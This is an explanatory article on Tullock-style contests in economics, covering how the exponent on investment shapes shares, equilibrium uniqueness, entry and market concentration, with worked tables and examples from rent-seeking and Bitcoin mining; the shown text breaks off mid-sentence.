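# Contests with increasing returns to investment: equilibrium and concentration compared with proportional contests

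## What is a contest, and what does its exponent measure?

In economics, a contest is a game in which participants make investments they cannot recover in order to win a prize or a share of one. Examples include firms lobbying for a licence, laboratories racing for a patent, litigants hiring lawyers and cities bidding for the Olympic Games. The theory grew out of the study of rent-seeking, the use of resources to capture existing wealth. Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, distinguishes contests, in which people fight over who will own something, from markets, in which they trade what they already own.

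Much of the theory depends on the exponent, a number that measures how much a larger investment helps. In the simplest contest, a participant who invests twice as much as a rival gets twice the reward. In others, the larger participant gets more than twice as much, because unit costs fall with size or because the prize-giver favours the front-runner.

### The prize, the shares and the payoff

Suppose that n participants compete for a prize worth V, and that participant i invests an amount q_i. The share of participant i is

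q_i^α / Σ q_j^α

where the sum runs over all participants and α, the exponent, is a positive number. Papers on the subject also write it as r or R. When α equals one, shares are proportional to investments, and the game is a proportional contest (or lottery contest). When α is greater than one, it is an increasing-returns contest.

The payoff to participant i is the value of the share minus the cost of the investment:

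V · share − c_i · q_i

Here c_i is participant i's cost per unit of investment. *Bitcoin* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018), a study of the market for cryptocurrency mining, uses this form with V = 1, as do most of the examples below. The prize does not depend on how much people invest, so a participant can gain share only by taking it from others.

If nobody invests, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Corchón divides the prize equally in that case, while Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, leave it unawarded. The choice matters little because nobody investing cannot be an equilibrium: when everyone else invests nothing, a contestant can win the whole prize by investing a tiny amount.

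An active participant is one who invests a positive amount. A contest open to thousands may have only a handful of active participants. A pure equilibrium is a set of definite investments, one for each participant, where nobody can gain by changing their own investment while the others keep theirs. John Nash proposed the concept in 1950. Proportional contests have exactly one pure equilibrium, but this is not true for every exponent.

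The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, measures how concentrated the shares are. It is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n equal participants. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal participants that would have the same HHI, in this case about 2.6.

### Where the formula comes from

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the formula to the study of rent-seeking in 1980. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) restate his game in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. Two players bid for a political favour whose value both know. The higher bidder may still lose, because the politician has other considerations or cannot distinguish perfectly between the bids. Each player's chance of winning is their bid raised to the power R, divided by the sum of the two bids, each raised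 to the power R. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, trace this ratio back to Luce's work on individual choice, published in 1959, and to an advertising game that Friedman published in 1958.

Many other formulas would also reward the larger investment, so the choice of this one needs a justification. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) justifies it with axioms, general requirements that together rule out the alternatives. Investing more must raise a participant's share. Shares must not depend on identity, so two participants who swap investments also swap shares. If one participant drops out, the rest must divide the prize in the same ratios as before. Multiplying every investment by the same factor must leave all shares unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether investments are measured in dollars or cents.

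The requirement about dropping out means that the ratio between Ann's share and Bob's never depends on Carol. Each investment must therefore translate into a score of its own, with shares proportional to scores. The requirement about common factors means that multiplying all investments by the same number must also multiply all scores by a single number, whether the investments are large or small. The only continuous, increasing functions with that property are powers, so the score is q^α. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) restates the argument compactly and notes that the proof needs at least three contestants.

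Any positive exponent α satisfies the axioms, so they give no reason to expect proportional rewards rather than increasing returns. One has to determine α separately for each contest.

The axioms do not suit every competition. Corchón calls the requirement about dropping out debatable and gives a sports league as a counterexample. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 always wins one match against Team 2 and draws the other. Team 2 always beats Team 3 twice. Team 3 is equally likely to beat Team 1 twice or lose to it twice. If Team 3 wins those matches, Team 2 finishes top with seven points; if it loses them, Team 1 finishes top with ten. Teams 1 and 2 therefore each win the league half the time, but without Team 3, Team 1 would always win. Under the formula, a third party cannot change the odds between two others in this way, so it is a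 better model of rivals drawing on a common pool than of tournaments made up of separate matches.

Head starts are also excluded. Yu considers three contestants who each start with one free unit of merit and add 2, 1 and 0 units through effort. The first has 3 of the 6 units, and so a one-half chance of winning. If everyone doubles their effort, the first has 5 of 9. The shares change although the ratios of effort do not, which violates the requirement about common factors. An incumbent's established reputation is roughly this kind of advantage, and the exponent does not capture it.

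### What the exponent does to two unequal participants

Let one participant invest 2 and another invest 1. Their investments never change in the table below; only the exponent does.

| Exponent α | Larger participant's share | Smaller participant's share | Reward per unit, larger relative to smaller | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0.556 |
| 1.1 | 68.2% | 31.8% | 1.07 | 0.566 |
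| 2 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 2.00 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 4.00 | 0.802 |

The plainest measure of the advantage of size is the reward per unit invested. With exponent α, a participant k times as large as another earns k^(α−1) times as much per unit. When α is 1, participants of every size earn the same per unit. When α is 1.1, the larger participant in the table, which is twice the size of the smaller one, earns 7% more per unit, and when α is 2 it earns double.

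These differences can determine whether the smaller participant makes a profit. If each unit costs a fifth of the prize, then at α = 1 the smaller participant receives 0.333 of the prize, pays 0.2 and keeps 0.133. At α = 2 it breaks even. At α = 3 it loses 0.089 and would do better to stay out.

In *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) define the exponent α as an elasticity, the percentage by which a participant's score rises when they invest 1% more. The participant's share rises by less, because their score is also part of the total. The derivative that Arnosti and Weinberg calculate implies that the share rises by about α × (1 − share) per cent. With an exponent of 2 and a share of 80%, investing 1% more raises the share by about 0.4%, from 80% to 80.3%.

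The term "increasing returns" describes the score at every size, but the reward only while a participant is small. Arnosti and Weinberg find that each extra unit of investment adds more to the reward than the last one did until the participant's share reaches (α − 1)/(2α), and adds less after that. This turning point is 25% when α = 2 and about 4.5% when α = 1.1. In a proportional contest it is zero, so returns diminish from the first unit.

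The exponent can also measure how reliably the larger investment wins. In one model, each participant's performance is investment multiplied by luck, and the best performance takes the prize. Jia and colleagues report that the chances of winning follow the share formula exactly if luck has an inverse exponential distribution. In their account, a low exponent means a noisy contest, and near zero the result is almost a random draw. As the exponent grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest investment is certain to win and everyone still pays. On this reading, a committee that learned to judge applications more accurately would raise the exponent even if the applicants' work and its cost to them stayed the same.

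An exponent of exactly one arises when each unit of investment buys an independent and equal chance of winning. Jia and colleagues describe an innovation tournament, analysed by Baye and Hoppe in 2003, in which firms pay for experiments and the firm with the best result wins. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best result, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments.

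### Economies of scale in cost raise the exponent

So far, each unit of investment has cost a participant the same amount. But many producers pay less per unit as they grow, because they get bulk discounts or use buildings and machinery more fully. A change of variables turns a contest with such costs into one with constant unit costs and a higher exponent, so the same theory applies.

Let q now stand for output (computing power, say, or lottery tickets) and suppose that output q costs c·q^β, where β below one means that unit costs fall with size. Suppose also that rewards follow output raised to the power α'. Define a new quantity z = q^β. The cost is then simply c·z. Since q = z^(1/β), the score q^α' becomes z^(α'/β). In terms of z, each unit costs the same and the exponent is

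α = α'/β

Arnosti and Weinberg make this substitution to combine both sources of advantage into one parameter. With proportional rewards (α' = 1), even very mild economies of scale raise the exponent above one. If β = 0.99, two units of output cost 2^0.99, or about 1.986, times as much as one, so the second unit costs about 98.6% as much as the first, and the exponent is 100/99. For an exponent of 1.1, the second unit has to cost about 88% as much as the first, and for an exponent of 2, about 41%.

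Damianov's *Should lotteries offer discounts on multiple tickets?* proves the same equivalence for a raffle with two bettors. Each ticket has the same chance of winning, but the organiser sells tickets at a bulk discount. Suppose x tickets cost the square root of x, so one ticket costs 1 and four cost 2. A bettor who spends 2 against a rival's 1 then holds four of the five tickets and has an 80% chance of winning, which matches the share in the table above for an exponent of 2.

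So a contest with a proportional rule, which treats every ticket or machine alike, still has increasing returns if large buyers pay less for each one. Conversely, rising unit costs can cancel a rule's increasing returns, as when α' = 1.2 and β = 1.2, which makes α equal to one. From here on, α means the exponent after this adjustment for costs, and the HHI refers to shares of the reward. Shares of spending can be considerably more even. In Damianov's raffle, the HHI is 0.556 for the bettors' spending and 0.680 for their chances of winning.

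The adjustment yields a single exponent only when cost is a power of output. Cornes and Hartley use a more general version that rewrites any increasing relation between effort and score as a cost curve, but that curve need not be a power function. A fixed entry fee, which participants pay once regardless of their own size, also favours large participants and cannot be included in α.

### A single winner does not imply an exponent above one

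Writers use "winner take all" for two separate properties. Cornes and Hartley apply it to any contest with a single winner, whatever the exponent, so their usage concerns whether the prize can be divided. He et al. apply it to the limit in which the exponent is infinite, which concerns how strongly the odds favour the largest investment.

A contest's exponent measures how strongly investment affects each contestant's chance of winning or share of the prize, whether the prize goes to one winner or is divided. In an ordinary raffle, one winner takes everything, but the exponent is one because someone with twice as many tickets has twice the chance. If a ministry divides a research budget among universities in proportion to the square of what each has spent on laboratories, every university gets something, but the exponent is two, so a university that has spent twice as much as another receives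 four times as much. The raffle's result is more unequal, but only the ministry's rule gives larger investors a more than proportional advantage.

Corchón notes that the share formula can give either a probability of winning or a fraction of the prize. A risk-neutral participant, who cares only about the average result, values an 80% chance of winning V the same as a certain payment of 0.8V. With risk-neutral participants, the two kinds of contest therefore have the same payoffs and equilibria, so the theory can treat them together. Risk-averse participants would prefer the certain fraction, so for them the two contests are different games.

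The distinction matters when analyzing data. After a single raffle, the HHI of actual winnings is always 1, however evenly the tickets were spread. Over many draws, the distribution of winnings gets closer to the odds. In Bitcoin mining, for instance, each block of transactions rewards one miner, but the network is designed to produce a block about every ten minutes, so a large miner's share of a month's rewards is close to its chance of winning each block. To estimate an exponent, one therefore has to compare investments with rewards over many prizes, or over one prize that several participants share.

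## What happens when rewards are proportional to investment?

A proportional contest always has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, and simple algebra gives each participant's investment, share and profit. These results are the benchmark for contests with higher exponents.

### Identical participants

Suppose that n participants (at least two) each pay c per unit and together invest Q. When one of them adds a unit, it earns V/Q, like all the others. But the prize is fixed, so the new unit also reduces what every existing unit earns, including the units that this participant already owns. A participant with share s bears the fraction s of that loss, so the net gain from a small extra unit, before its cost, is

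V(1 − s)/Q

A participant with 1% of all investment gains almost the full V/Q from another unit, because rivals bear nearly all of the dilution, while one with 50% gains only half of V/Q. As a participant expands, both s and Q rise, so each unit adds less than the one before. The payoff is therefore concave in investment, with a single peak where the gain from another unit, after dilution, has fallen to c.

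In equilibrium this condition holds for every active participant, so participants with the same costs have the same share. Nobody stays out, because an outsider's first unit would earn the full V/Q, which is more than c. Each of the n participants therefore has a share of 1/n. Substituting s = 1/n into the condition gives total spending of V(n − 1)/n, so each participant spends V(n − 1)/n² and makes a profit of V/n².

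| Participants | Each one's spending | Total spending | Each one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

The unit cost c does not appear in these results. If it doubles for all participants, each buys half as much and spends the same amount. Economists use *dissipation* to mean total spending as a fraction of the prize. It approaches 100% as the number of identical participants grows.

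Participants would all be better off if they agreed to spend less. If two participants each spent 5% of the prize, they would still get half each, and after subtracting their spending would keep 45% rather than 25%. But if one spends 5%, the other can raise spending to 25%, win 83% of the prize and keep 58%.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, prove that every such agreement between two participants fails in this way. In their setting, an intermediary, such as a cartel organiser, chooses both participants' spending and may coordinate it at random, but cannot punish anyone who leaves. Let V = 1 and let the chosen spending levels be a and b. The gains each participant would make by switching alone to 1/4 add up to g(a) + g(b), where g(x) = x + 1/(1 + 4x) − 3/4. This function is zero at x = 1/4 and positive everywhere else.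 So under any plan other than both spending 1/4, at least one participant would do better to leave and spend a quarter of the prize. The result does not cover an intermediary who can punish, for example by having the other participant respond with very heavy spending, so collusion is more realistic where the same rivals meet repeatedly.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

When costs differ, finding an equilibrium looks harder because each participant's best investment depends on everyone else's. With V = 1 and c = 1, the best response to rivals who invest y in total is √y − y. This increases until y reaches 1/4, then decreases, and is zero once y reaches 1. Many standard proofs of uniqueness do not work here because they require best responses that always increase or always decrease as rivals invest more.

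Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, avoid the problem by working with total investment instead. For any total Q, they find the investment by participant i that would be a best response to the rest of that total. Dividing it by Q gives the participant's share function. When participant i is active, the condition for the best investment is c_i = V(1 − s)/Q, and solving for s gives

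s_i(Q) = max(1 − c_i·Q/V, 0)

Participant i's share is close to 1 when total investment Q is close to zero. It falls linearly as Q grows and reaches zero at Q = V/c_i. If Q is larger than that, participant i invests nothing.

In an equilibrium, the shares of total investment Q must sum to one. The sum is nearly n when Q is tiny, because each of the n shares is nearly one, and it is zero when Q is very large. As Q increases, the sum is continuous and strictly decreasing until it reaches zero, so it equals one at exactly one value of Q. That value determines everyone's share, and multiplying each share by Q gives each investment, so there is exactly one pure equilibrium.

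For example, suppose V = 1 and two participants have unit costs of 0.5 and 1. Their share functions are 1 − 0.5Q and 1 − Q. At a total investment of 0.5, the shares would be 75% and 50%, which sum to 125%. At 0.8, they would be 60% and 20%, which sum to 80%. The shares sum to 100% only at a total of 2/3, where they are two thirds and one third.

This argument depends on concavity, which guarantees that the point where net gain equals cost is the participant's best choice and not merely a local peak or a trough. Concavity also rules out equilibria in which participants choose their investments at random. If rivals randomise, a participant's expected payoff is an average of concave curves, which is also concave. The participant therefore still has a single best investment and no reason to randomise.

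Szidarovszky and Okuguchi (1997) first proved that the equilibrium is unique, in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games*. Their proof covers any contest in which scores rise with investment at a constant or decreasing rate, including every exponent up to one. They also showed that no participant expects to lose money in equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley later proved uniqueness more directly, using share functions.

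High costs can exclude participants when the exponent is one, but not when it is below one, because the first small investment is then so productive that everyone invests something. Cornes and Hartley consider this universal participation implausible and attribute it to the power formula rather than to diminishing returns as such. If the score is instead (q + k)^α − k^α, with k positive, returns still diminish but participants with high costs can drop out.

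Participants may not reach an equilibrium by trial and error, even if it is unique. Suppose they take turns, each choosing the best response to the others' current investments. With two identical participants, V = 1 and c = 1, if one starts at 0.04, the other responds with 0.16, the first with 0.24 and the second with 0.2499, which is close to the equilibrium of 0.25. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) proves that this process converges for any number of identical participants, provided that everyone keeps getting turns. When participants differ, however, the process can cycle forever, even though the equilibrium is still unique.

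### Unequal costs and the break-even cost

At the equilibrium total, each unit of investment earns V/Q. Arnosti and Weinberg call this the break-even cost, c*, because anyone who pays more than c* per unit would lose money by investing. Substituting c* into the share function gives

share of participant i = max(1 − c_i/c*, 0)

So each active participant's share of the contest is the percentage by which their unit cost is below the break-even cost, c*. A participant whose cost is 5% below c* has a 5% share, and one whose cost is 10% below has a 10% share. The second participant's share is twice as large, although their unit cost is only about 5% lower than the first's.

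The value of c* is the sum of the active participants' costs divided by one less than the number of active participants. The active participants can be found by starting with the two with the lowest costs and adding the others in order of increasing cost, recalculating c* each time, until the next participant's cost is at or above c*.

If ten participants have a cost of 1 and an eleventh has a cost of 0.8, the costs sum to 10.8 and c* is 10.8/10 = 1.08. The lower-cost participant has a share of 1 − 0.8/1.08, or about 26%, and each of the others has about 7.4%. A 20% cost advantage gives this participant three and a half times the share of each rival. If all eleven had a cost of 1, each would have 9.1%.

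The next table keeps the ten participants at a cost of 1 and varies the number at 0.8.

| Participants at cost 0.8 | Break-even cost | Share of each at cost 0.8 | Share of each at cost 1 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.111 | – | 10.0% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.080 | 25.9% | 7.4% | 0.122 |
| 2 | 1.055 | 24.1% | 5.2% | 0.143 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 22.6% | 3.2% | 0.163 |
| 4 | 1.015 | 21.2% | 1.5% | 0.182 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 20.0% | 0% | 0.200 |

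Each low-cost newcomer raises total investment and lowers the break-even cost. Each of the first five also makes the contest more concentrated, because participants with a cost of 1 lose share and eventually stop investing. Once there are five low-cost participants, only they invest, out of fifteen potential participants. Adding another hundred participants with a cost of 1 would change nothing, since none of them would invest. But a sixth low-cost participant would reduce the HHI to 1/6.

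Arnosti and Weinberg give a simple test for whether a participant will invest. It adds up the percentages by which each cheaper rival's cost is below the participant's own, and the participant invests only if the total is less than 100. These percentages are the shares the rivals would have if the break-even cost equaled the participant's cost. If they total less than 100, the actual break-even cost must be higher than the participant's cost, so the participant invests. In the table, participants with a cost of 1 invest when four rivals are 20% cheaper, because the total is 80, but not when five are, because the total is 100. Three rivals who are 20% cheaper and five who are 10% cheaper would also keep a participant out, since the total is 110.

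With only two participants, neither can drive the other out, because that would require a cost of zero. With three, *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) finds that the most expensive stays out if their cost exceeds the sum of the other two. Participants with costs of 0.4 and 0.5 would therefore exclude a third with a cost of 1, but not one with a cost of 0.85.

In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, the costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, all less than twice the lowest. However long the list, only the first seven participants invest. The participant with the lowest cost gets 43% of the prize, the second gets 24%, and the seventh gets only 0.6%. In another example, with costs of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, everyone invests, but the two with the lowest costs get more than three quarters of the prize. The number of participants who invest can therefore be a poor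 guide to how evenly they share the prize.

Differences in how much participants value the prize have the same effect as differences in cost. Behaviour depends on the ratio of unit cost to valuation, so someone who values the prize half as much behaves like someone whose costs are twice as high. Contenders who value the prize less tend to stay out. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses unequal valuations to explain why few groups actively compete for political favours, and why they spend little compared with what the favours are worth.

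### Total profit equals the concentration index

The share formula also determines profits. A participant with share s has a unit cost of (1 − s)c* and invests sQ units. Since c*Q equals the prize, their spending is s(1 − s)V. They receive sV, so their profit is

s²V

Profit therefore grows with the square of the share. In the example with eleven participants, the low-cost participant makes a profit of 6.7% of the prize, and each of the others makes about 0.55%. The low-cost participant has three and a half times the share of any other, so it makes about twelve times the profit.

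When everyone values the prize at V, total profit is V times the sum of squared shares, so total profit as a fraction of the prize equals the HHI, as Arnosti and Weinberg point out. In the example, both are about 12%, and spending uses up the remaining 88%. Cornes and Hartley show that m active participants never spend more than (m − 1)/m of the prize, and spend that much only if they all have the same cost.

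A result about ordinary markets explains this link between profit and concentration. In a Cournot oligopoly, a few firms each decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. In *Markets for Influence*, Menezes and Quiggin (2009) describe how a proportional contest is equivalent to such a market if customers always spend the same total amount, V. Investment corresponds to the firms' output, and c* corresponds to the market price. A participant's share equals the firm's profit margin, the fraction of the price left after paying the unit cost.

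*“Price Cost Margins and Market Structure” Revisited* (Waterson, 2002) explains that in a Cournot oligopoly, the ratio of profit (before fixed costs) to revenue equals the HHI divided by the elasticity of demand. This elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sold falls when the price rises by 1%. If customers always spend the same amount, the elasticity is one, so the ratio equals the HHI.

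Waterson also warns against treating a high index as proof of collusion, because it can reflect the greater efficiency of some firms. For example, if all eleven participants have a cost of 1, total profit as a share of the prize and the HHI are both 9.1%. When one participant's cost falls to 0.8, both rise to 12.2% without any coordination. Profit for each of the other ten falls from 0.83% of the prize to 0.55%.

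These results assume that participants can buy as much as they want at a constant unit cost. Menezes and Quiggin consider candidates who buy votes at a price that rises with the total number bought. If each candidate fixes a budget, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, as before. If each instead fixes the number of votes to buy, total spending is only (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the prize, which for two candidates is a third rather than half. This is because a candidate who buys more votes drives up the price, which reduces the number of votes that rivals with fixed budgets can buy, while rivals with fixed targets pay more and get the same number. Buying more votes therefore gains a candidate less when rivals have fixed targets, so everyone spends less. If candidates instead offer a price per vote and all voters sell to the highest bidder, total spending equals the prize.

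With constant unit costs and equal valuations, only cost differences can make active participants' shares unequal in a proportional contest. If costs are equal, the HHI is 1/n, which entry can make arbitrarily small. There is no minimum share, unlike when α is above one. The share formula implies that each active participant's unit cost is proportional to one minus its share. If one participant has a 30% share and another has 3%, the larger one's cost must be 0.70/0.97 of the smaller one's, or about 28% lower. If the actual difference is much smaller, the proportional model cannot explain their shares, and size may confer some other advantage.

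## How few participants remain when returns increase?

When the exponent α is above one, very small participants cannot make a profit in equilibrium. In any pure equilibrium, every active participant has a share of at least 1 − 1/α, so at most α/(α − 1) participants invest. With an exponent of 1.1, at most eleven participants invest, even if thousands of others could enter at the same cost.

### The minimum share

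The proof takes two steps. An active participant with share x_i who invests 1% more raises that share by about α(1 − x_i) per cent, and spending rises by 1%. At the best investment, the extra reward equals the extra cost, so

c_i·q_i = α·x_i(1 − x_i)·V

The left side is the participant's spending. Nobody has to accept a loss, since investing nothing costs nothing, so spending cannot exceed the reward, x_i·V. Dividing both by x_i·V gives α(1 − x_i) ≤ 1, or

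x_i ≥ 1 − 1/α

The shares sum to one, so the number of active participants cannot exceed one divided by the minimum share, which is α/(α − 1).

The table gives both limits for several exponents. Its second column shows what a second unit of output must cost, relative to the first, for economies of scale alone to produce that exponent.

| Exponent α | Cost of second unit relative to first | Minimum share | Maximum number of active participants |
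|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 98.6% | 1% | 101 |
| 1.05 | 93.5% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 1.1 | 87.8% | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1.25 | 74.1% | 20% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 58.7% | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | 41.4% | 50% | 2 |

A discount of only 1.4% on the second unit can limit a contest to 101 participants because the saving grows with every doubling of output and profit margins are thin when there are many participants. At α = 1.01, a producer a thousand times as large as another pays 6.6% less per unit, and at α = 1.1 it pays 47% less. In a proportional contest with a hundred identical participants, profit margins are only about 1%, so even a small cost disadvantage can turn a profit into a loss.

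The cap does not depend on the unit cost or the size of the prize, and it matters only if there are more potential participants than it allows. With an exponent of 1.1, the cap is 11, so five identical participants would all invest and get 20% each, as they would in a proportional contest. When α/(α − 1) is not a whole number, the cap is that value rounded down. For example, an exponent of 9/7 gives 4.5, so at most four participants can be active.

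Perez-Castrillo and Verdier found all the pure equilibria for identical participants in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games* (1992). Cornes and Hartley proved the minimum share and the cap for participants of unequal efficiency in their 2001 paper, published in a journal in 2005. Arnosti and Weinberg derived both limits for Bitcoin miners in 2018. They did not cite Cornes and Hartley, and the two earlier studies of entry they compared their work with covered only proportional contests.

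Cornes and Hartley show that if participants are identical, α is above 1 and no more than 2, and there are enough potential participants, there is always an equilibrium with as many active participants as the cap allows. Other equilibria may have fewer.

If α is above 2, each active participant would need more than half the prize, so only one could be active. But a lone participant could always invest less and still keep the whole prize, so no positive investment is optimal, and there is no pure equilibrium.

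### Why a small investment loses money

A participant in a proportional contest can respond to growing competition by gradually investing less, since even a very small investment can be profitable. With increasing returns, the first units of investment add very little to the score. Cornes and Hartley show that as investment rises from zero, the participant's payoff first falls below zero. It may then rise to a peak, but it eventually becomes negative again. The best choice is either the investment at that peak or nothing.

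Suppose the prize is 1, each unit of investment costs 1, and a single rival invests 0.5. The next table gives the payoff from different investments.

| Investment | Payoff when α = 1 | Payoff when α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.041 | −0.040 |
| 0.10 | +0.067 | −0.062 |
| 0.25 | +0.083 | −0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.150 | −0.058 |

With an exponent of 1, any investment below 0.5 makes a profit. With an exponent of 2, every investment loses money except 0.5, which breaks even and wins half the prize. If the rival invested slightly more than 0.5, every investment would lose money, and the participant would do best to invest nothing. Its share would therefore drop straight from 50% to zero.

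The same happens at every exponent above one. As rivals invest more, a participant's best share falls until it reaches 1 − 1/α and then jumps to zero. He and colleagues contrast this sudden exit with the smooth decline in share when the exponent is one or less. They also find a range of total scores at which the same participant could be either in or out, depending on whether the total already includes its own contribution. This is why a contest can have more than one equilibrium.

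A contest with many participants works the same way. Suppose α = 1.1 and eleven identical participants each spend 1/11 of the prize, so they all break even. If a twelfth with the same unit cost spends 1% of the prize, it gets 0.8%. If it spends 5%, it gets 4.5%, and if it matches the others by spending 9.1%, it gets 8.3%. No investment is profitable for the twelfth participant. In a proportional contest with eleven identical participants, the first unit that a twelfth bought would earn about 10% more than it cost.

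### Identical costs do not prevent concentration

When the exponent α is above one, participants with identical costs can no longer divide the prize into ever smaller shares. With a thousand identical participants, the HHI is 0.001 when α = 1 but at least 0.091 when α = 1.1. The HHI is higher because some participants stay out. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that active participants with the same cost invest the same amount, so those who invest still have equal shares.

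The lower limit on the HHI follows from adding up profits. Each active participant receives x_i·V and spends α·x_i(1 − x_i)·V. If H stands for the HHI, then

total profit = V·(1 − α(1 − H))

When α = 1, this is V·H, the result for proportional contests. Since no participant makes a loss, the total cannot be negative, so

H ≥ 1 − 1/α

The HHI equals this limit only if every active participant has the minimum share and breaks even, which requires α/(α − 1) to be a whole number. For α = 9/7, the limit is 0.222, but at most four participants can be active, so the lowest possible HHI is 0.25.

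These figures can be compared with the threshold used in US merger policy. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The guidelines calculate the index from percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and the threshold is 0.18 on the scale used here. A market of equal firms is above the threshold with five firms (2,000) but below it with six (1,667). In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for the guidelines, announced that they remained in effect.

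The limit 1 − 1/α reaches 0.18 at an exponent of about 1.22, but the critical exponent is lower, at 1.2, because the number of participants must be whole. Six equal participants can be active at exactly 1.2, but at most five can be active at any higher exponent, so the HHI is then at least 0.2. An exponent above 1.2 therefore guarantees a highly concentrated contest, whatever the participants' costs and however many could enter.

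The guidelines apply this threshold to mergers, and presume harm only if the merger also raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises it by 2ab if the other shares stay the same. Once α exceeds about 1.08, every active participant has a share of more than 7.1%, so a merger between any two would raise the index by more than 100 points. This doesn't establish that concentration is harmful in a contest, because the guidelines cover competition in product markets. In a contest with a fixed prize, fewer participants may simply mean less spending.

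### Cost differences add to the minimum share

Arnosti and Weinberg later gave more prominence to costs. The abstract of their 2022 journal article attributes the concentrated ownership of mining equipment to small differences in operating costs, and does not mention economies of scale. Their 2018 paper had combined the two. If participants i and j are both active, then

x_i ≥ 1 − c_i/(α·c_j)

To derive this, suppose that i has the lower cost. Dividing the condition for i's spending by the one for j's, and rearranging, gives

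1 − x_i = (c_i/c_j) · (q_j/q_i)^(α−1) · (1 − x_j)

When both are active, the participant with the lower cost invests more, so the middle factor is at most one. Participant j's share is at least 1 − 1/α, so 1 − x_j is at most 1/α. Replacing both factors with these upper limits gives the bound. If i has the higher cost, its ordinary minimum share of 1 − 1/α is at least as large as the bound.

The table gives the share that this formula guarantees to a participant whose cost is below that of an active rival.

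| Cost advantage over the rival | α = 1 | α = 1.1 | α = 1.25 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.1% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 13.6% | 24% | 36.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 28% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 27.3% | 36% | 46.7% |

However many other participants are active, a cost advantage of 20% guarantees about 27% of the whole prize at α = 1.1, compared with 20% in a proportional contest.

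When α is above one, the true minimum is higher than the derived bound, because the derivation sets the middle factor, which reflects the difference in size, to one. Keeping that factor raises the guaranteed share at α = 1.1 from 27% to about 36%. In a proportional contest the factor is always one, so the guaranteed share stays at 20%.

In the earlier contest, one participant has a unit cost of 0.8 and ten have a unit cost of 1. With an exponent of one, the first gets a share of 26% and the others get 7.4% each. With an exponent of 1.1, a share of 7.4% is below the minimum, so some of the ten must leave. In the equilibrium with the most participants, the lower-cost participant gets about 36%, seven others get about 9.2% each and three invest nothing. The HHI rises from 0.122 to 0.187, above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Neither the cost advantage nor the higher exponent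 would be enough by itself to reach that threshold. The cost advantage with an exponent of one gives an HHI of 0.122, and an exponent of 1.1 with equal costs allows an HHI as low as 0.091.

The bound applies only when both participants are active. In a proportional contest, anyone with a lower cost than an active participant is also active, but Arnosti and Weinberg show that this can fail with increasing returns. Suppose that α = 2 and several participants have a unit cost of 1, while one has a unit cost of about 0.71. In every pure equilibrium, two of the participants with a cost of 1 invest 0.5 each, and the one with the lowest cost stays out. If it bought 0.71 units, it would win half the prize but spend the same amount, and any other investment would lose money. When α = 1.1, eleven active participants can keep out a rival whose costs are about 8% lower.

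### When participants have different exponents

Economies of scale can differ between participants. A firm with automated plants may have unit costs that fall steeply with output, while a competitor that works by hand pays the same for every unit. Cornes and Hartley allow each participant its own exponent, r_i, and find that an active participant's minimum share depends only on its own exponent. The minimum is a third of the prize for an exponent of 1.5, and there is no positive minimum for an exponent of one or less.

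When participants have different exponents, the number that can be active depends on their minimum shares, which must add up to no more than 100%. For instance, participants with exponents of 1.25, 1.5 and 2 cannot all be active, because their minimum shares are 20%, 33% and 50%, which total 103%. He and colleagues note that at most one participant with an exponent above 2 can be active, since each would need more than half the prize. But a large participant with increasing returns can compete alongside many small ones with constant returns, because the small ones can be profitable at any size.

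In a pure equilibrium, therefore, an active participant with share s of the prize has an exponent of at most 1/(1 − s). A participant with 2% of the prize has an exponent of at most about 1.02, but its larger rivals could have much higher ones. The smallest active share limits the exponent of the whole contest only if all participants have the same technology.

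## Is there still only one equilibrium?

A proportional contest has exactly one pure equilibrium, whatever the participants' costs. When the exponent α is above one and many participants could enter, there are typically several pure equilibria, which differ in how many participants invest and which ones do. Contests with few potential participants can still have just one, and some contests have none.

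There can be more than one equilibrium because of the sudden exit described above, in which a participant does best to invest nothing once its rivals invest heavily enough. Those already investing can therefore keep everyone else out, and many different groups may be able to do this.

### How many participants can be active

Suppose that all participants are identical, with V = 1 and a unit cost of 1, so an investment of 0.1 costs 10% of the prize. If the rivals' scores add up to S, a participant who invests q receives q^α/(q^α + S) and pays q. The participant at least breaks even when

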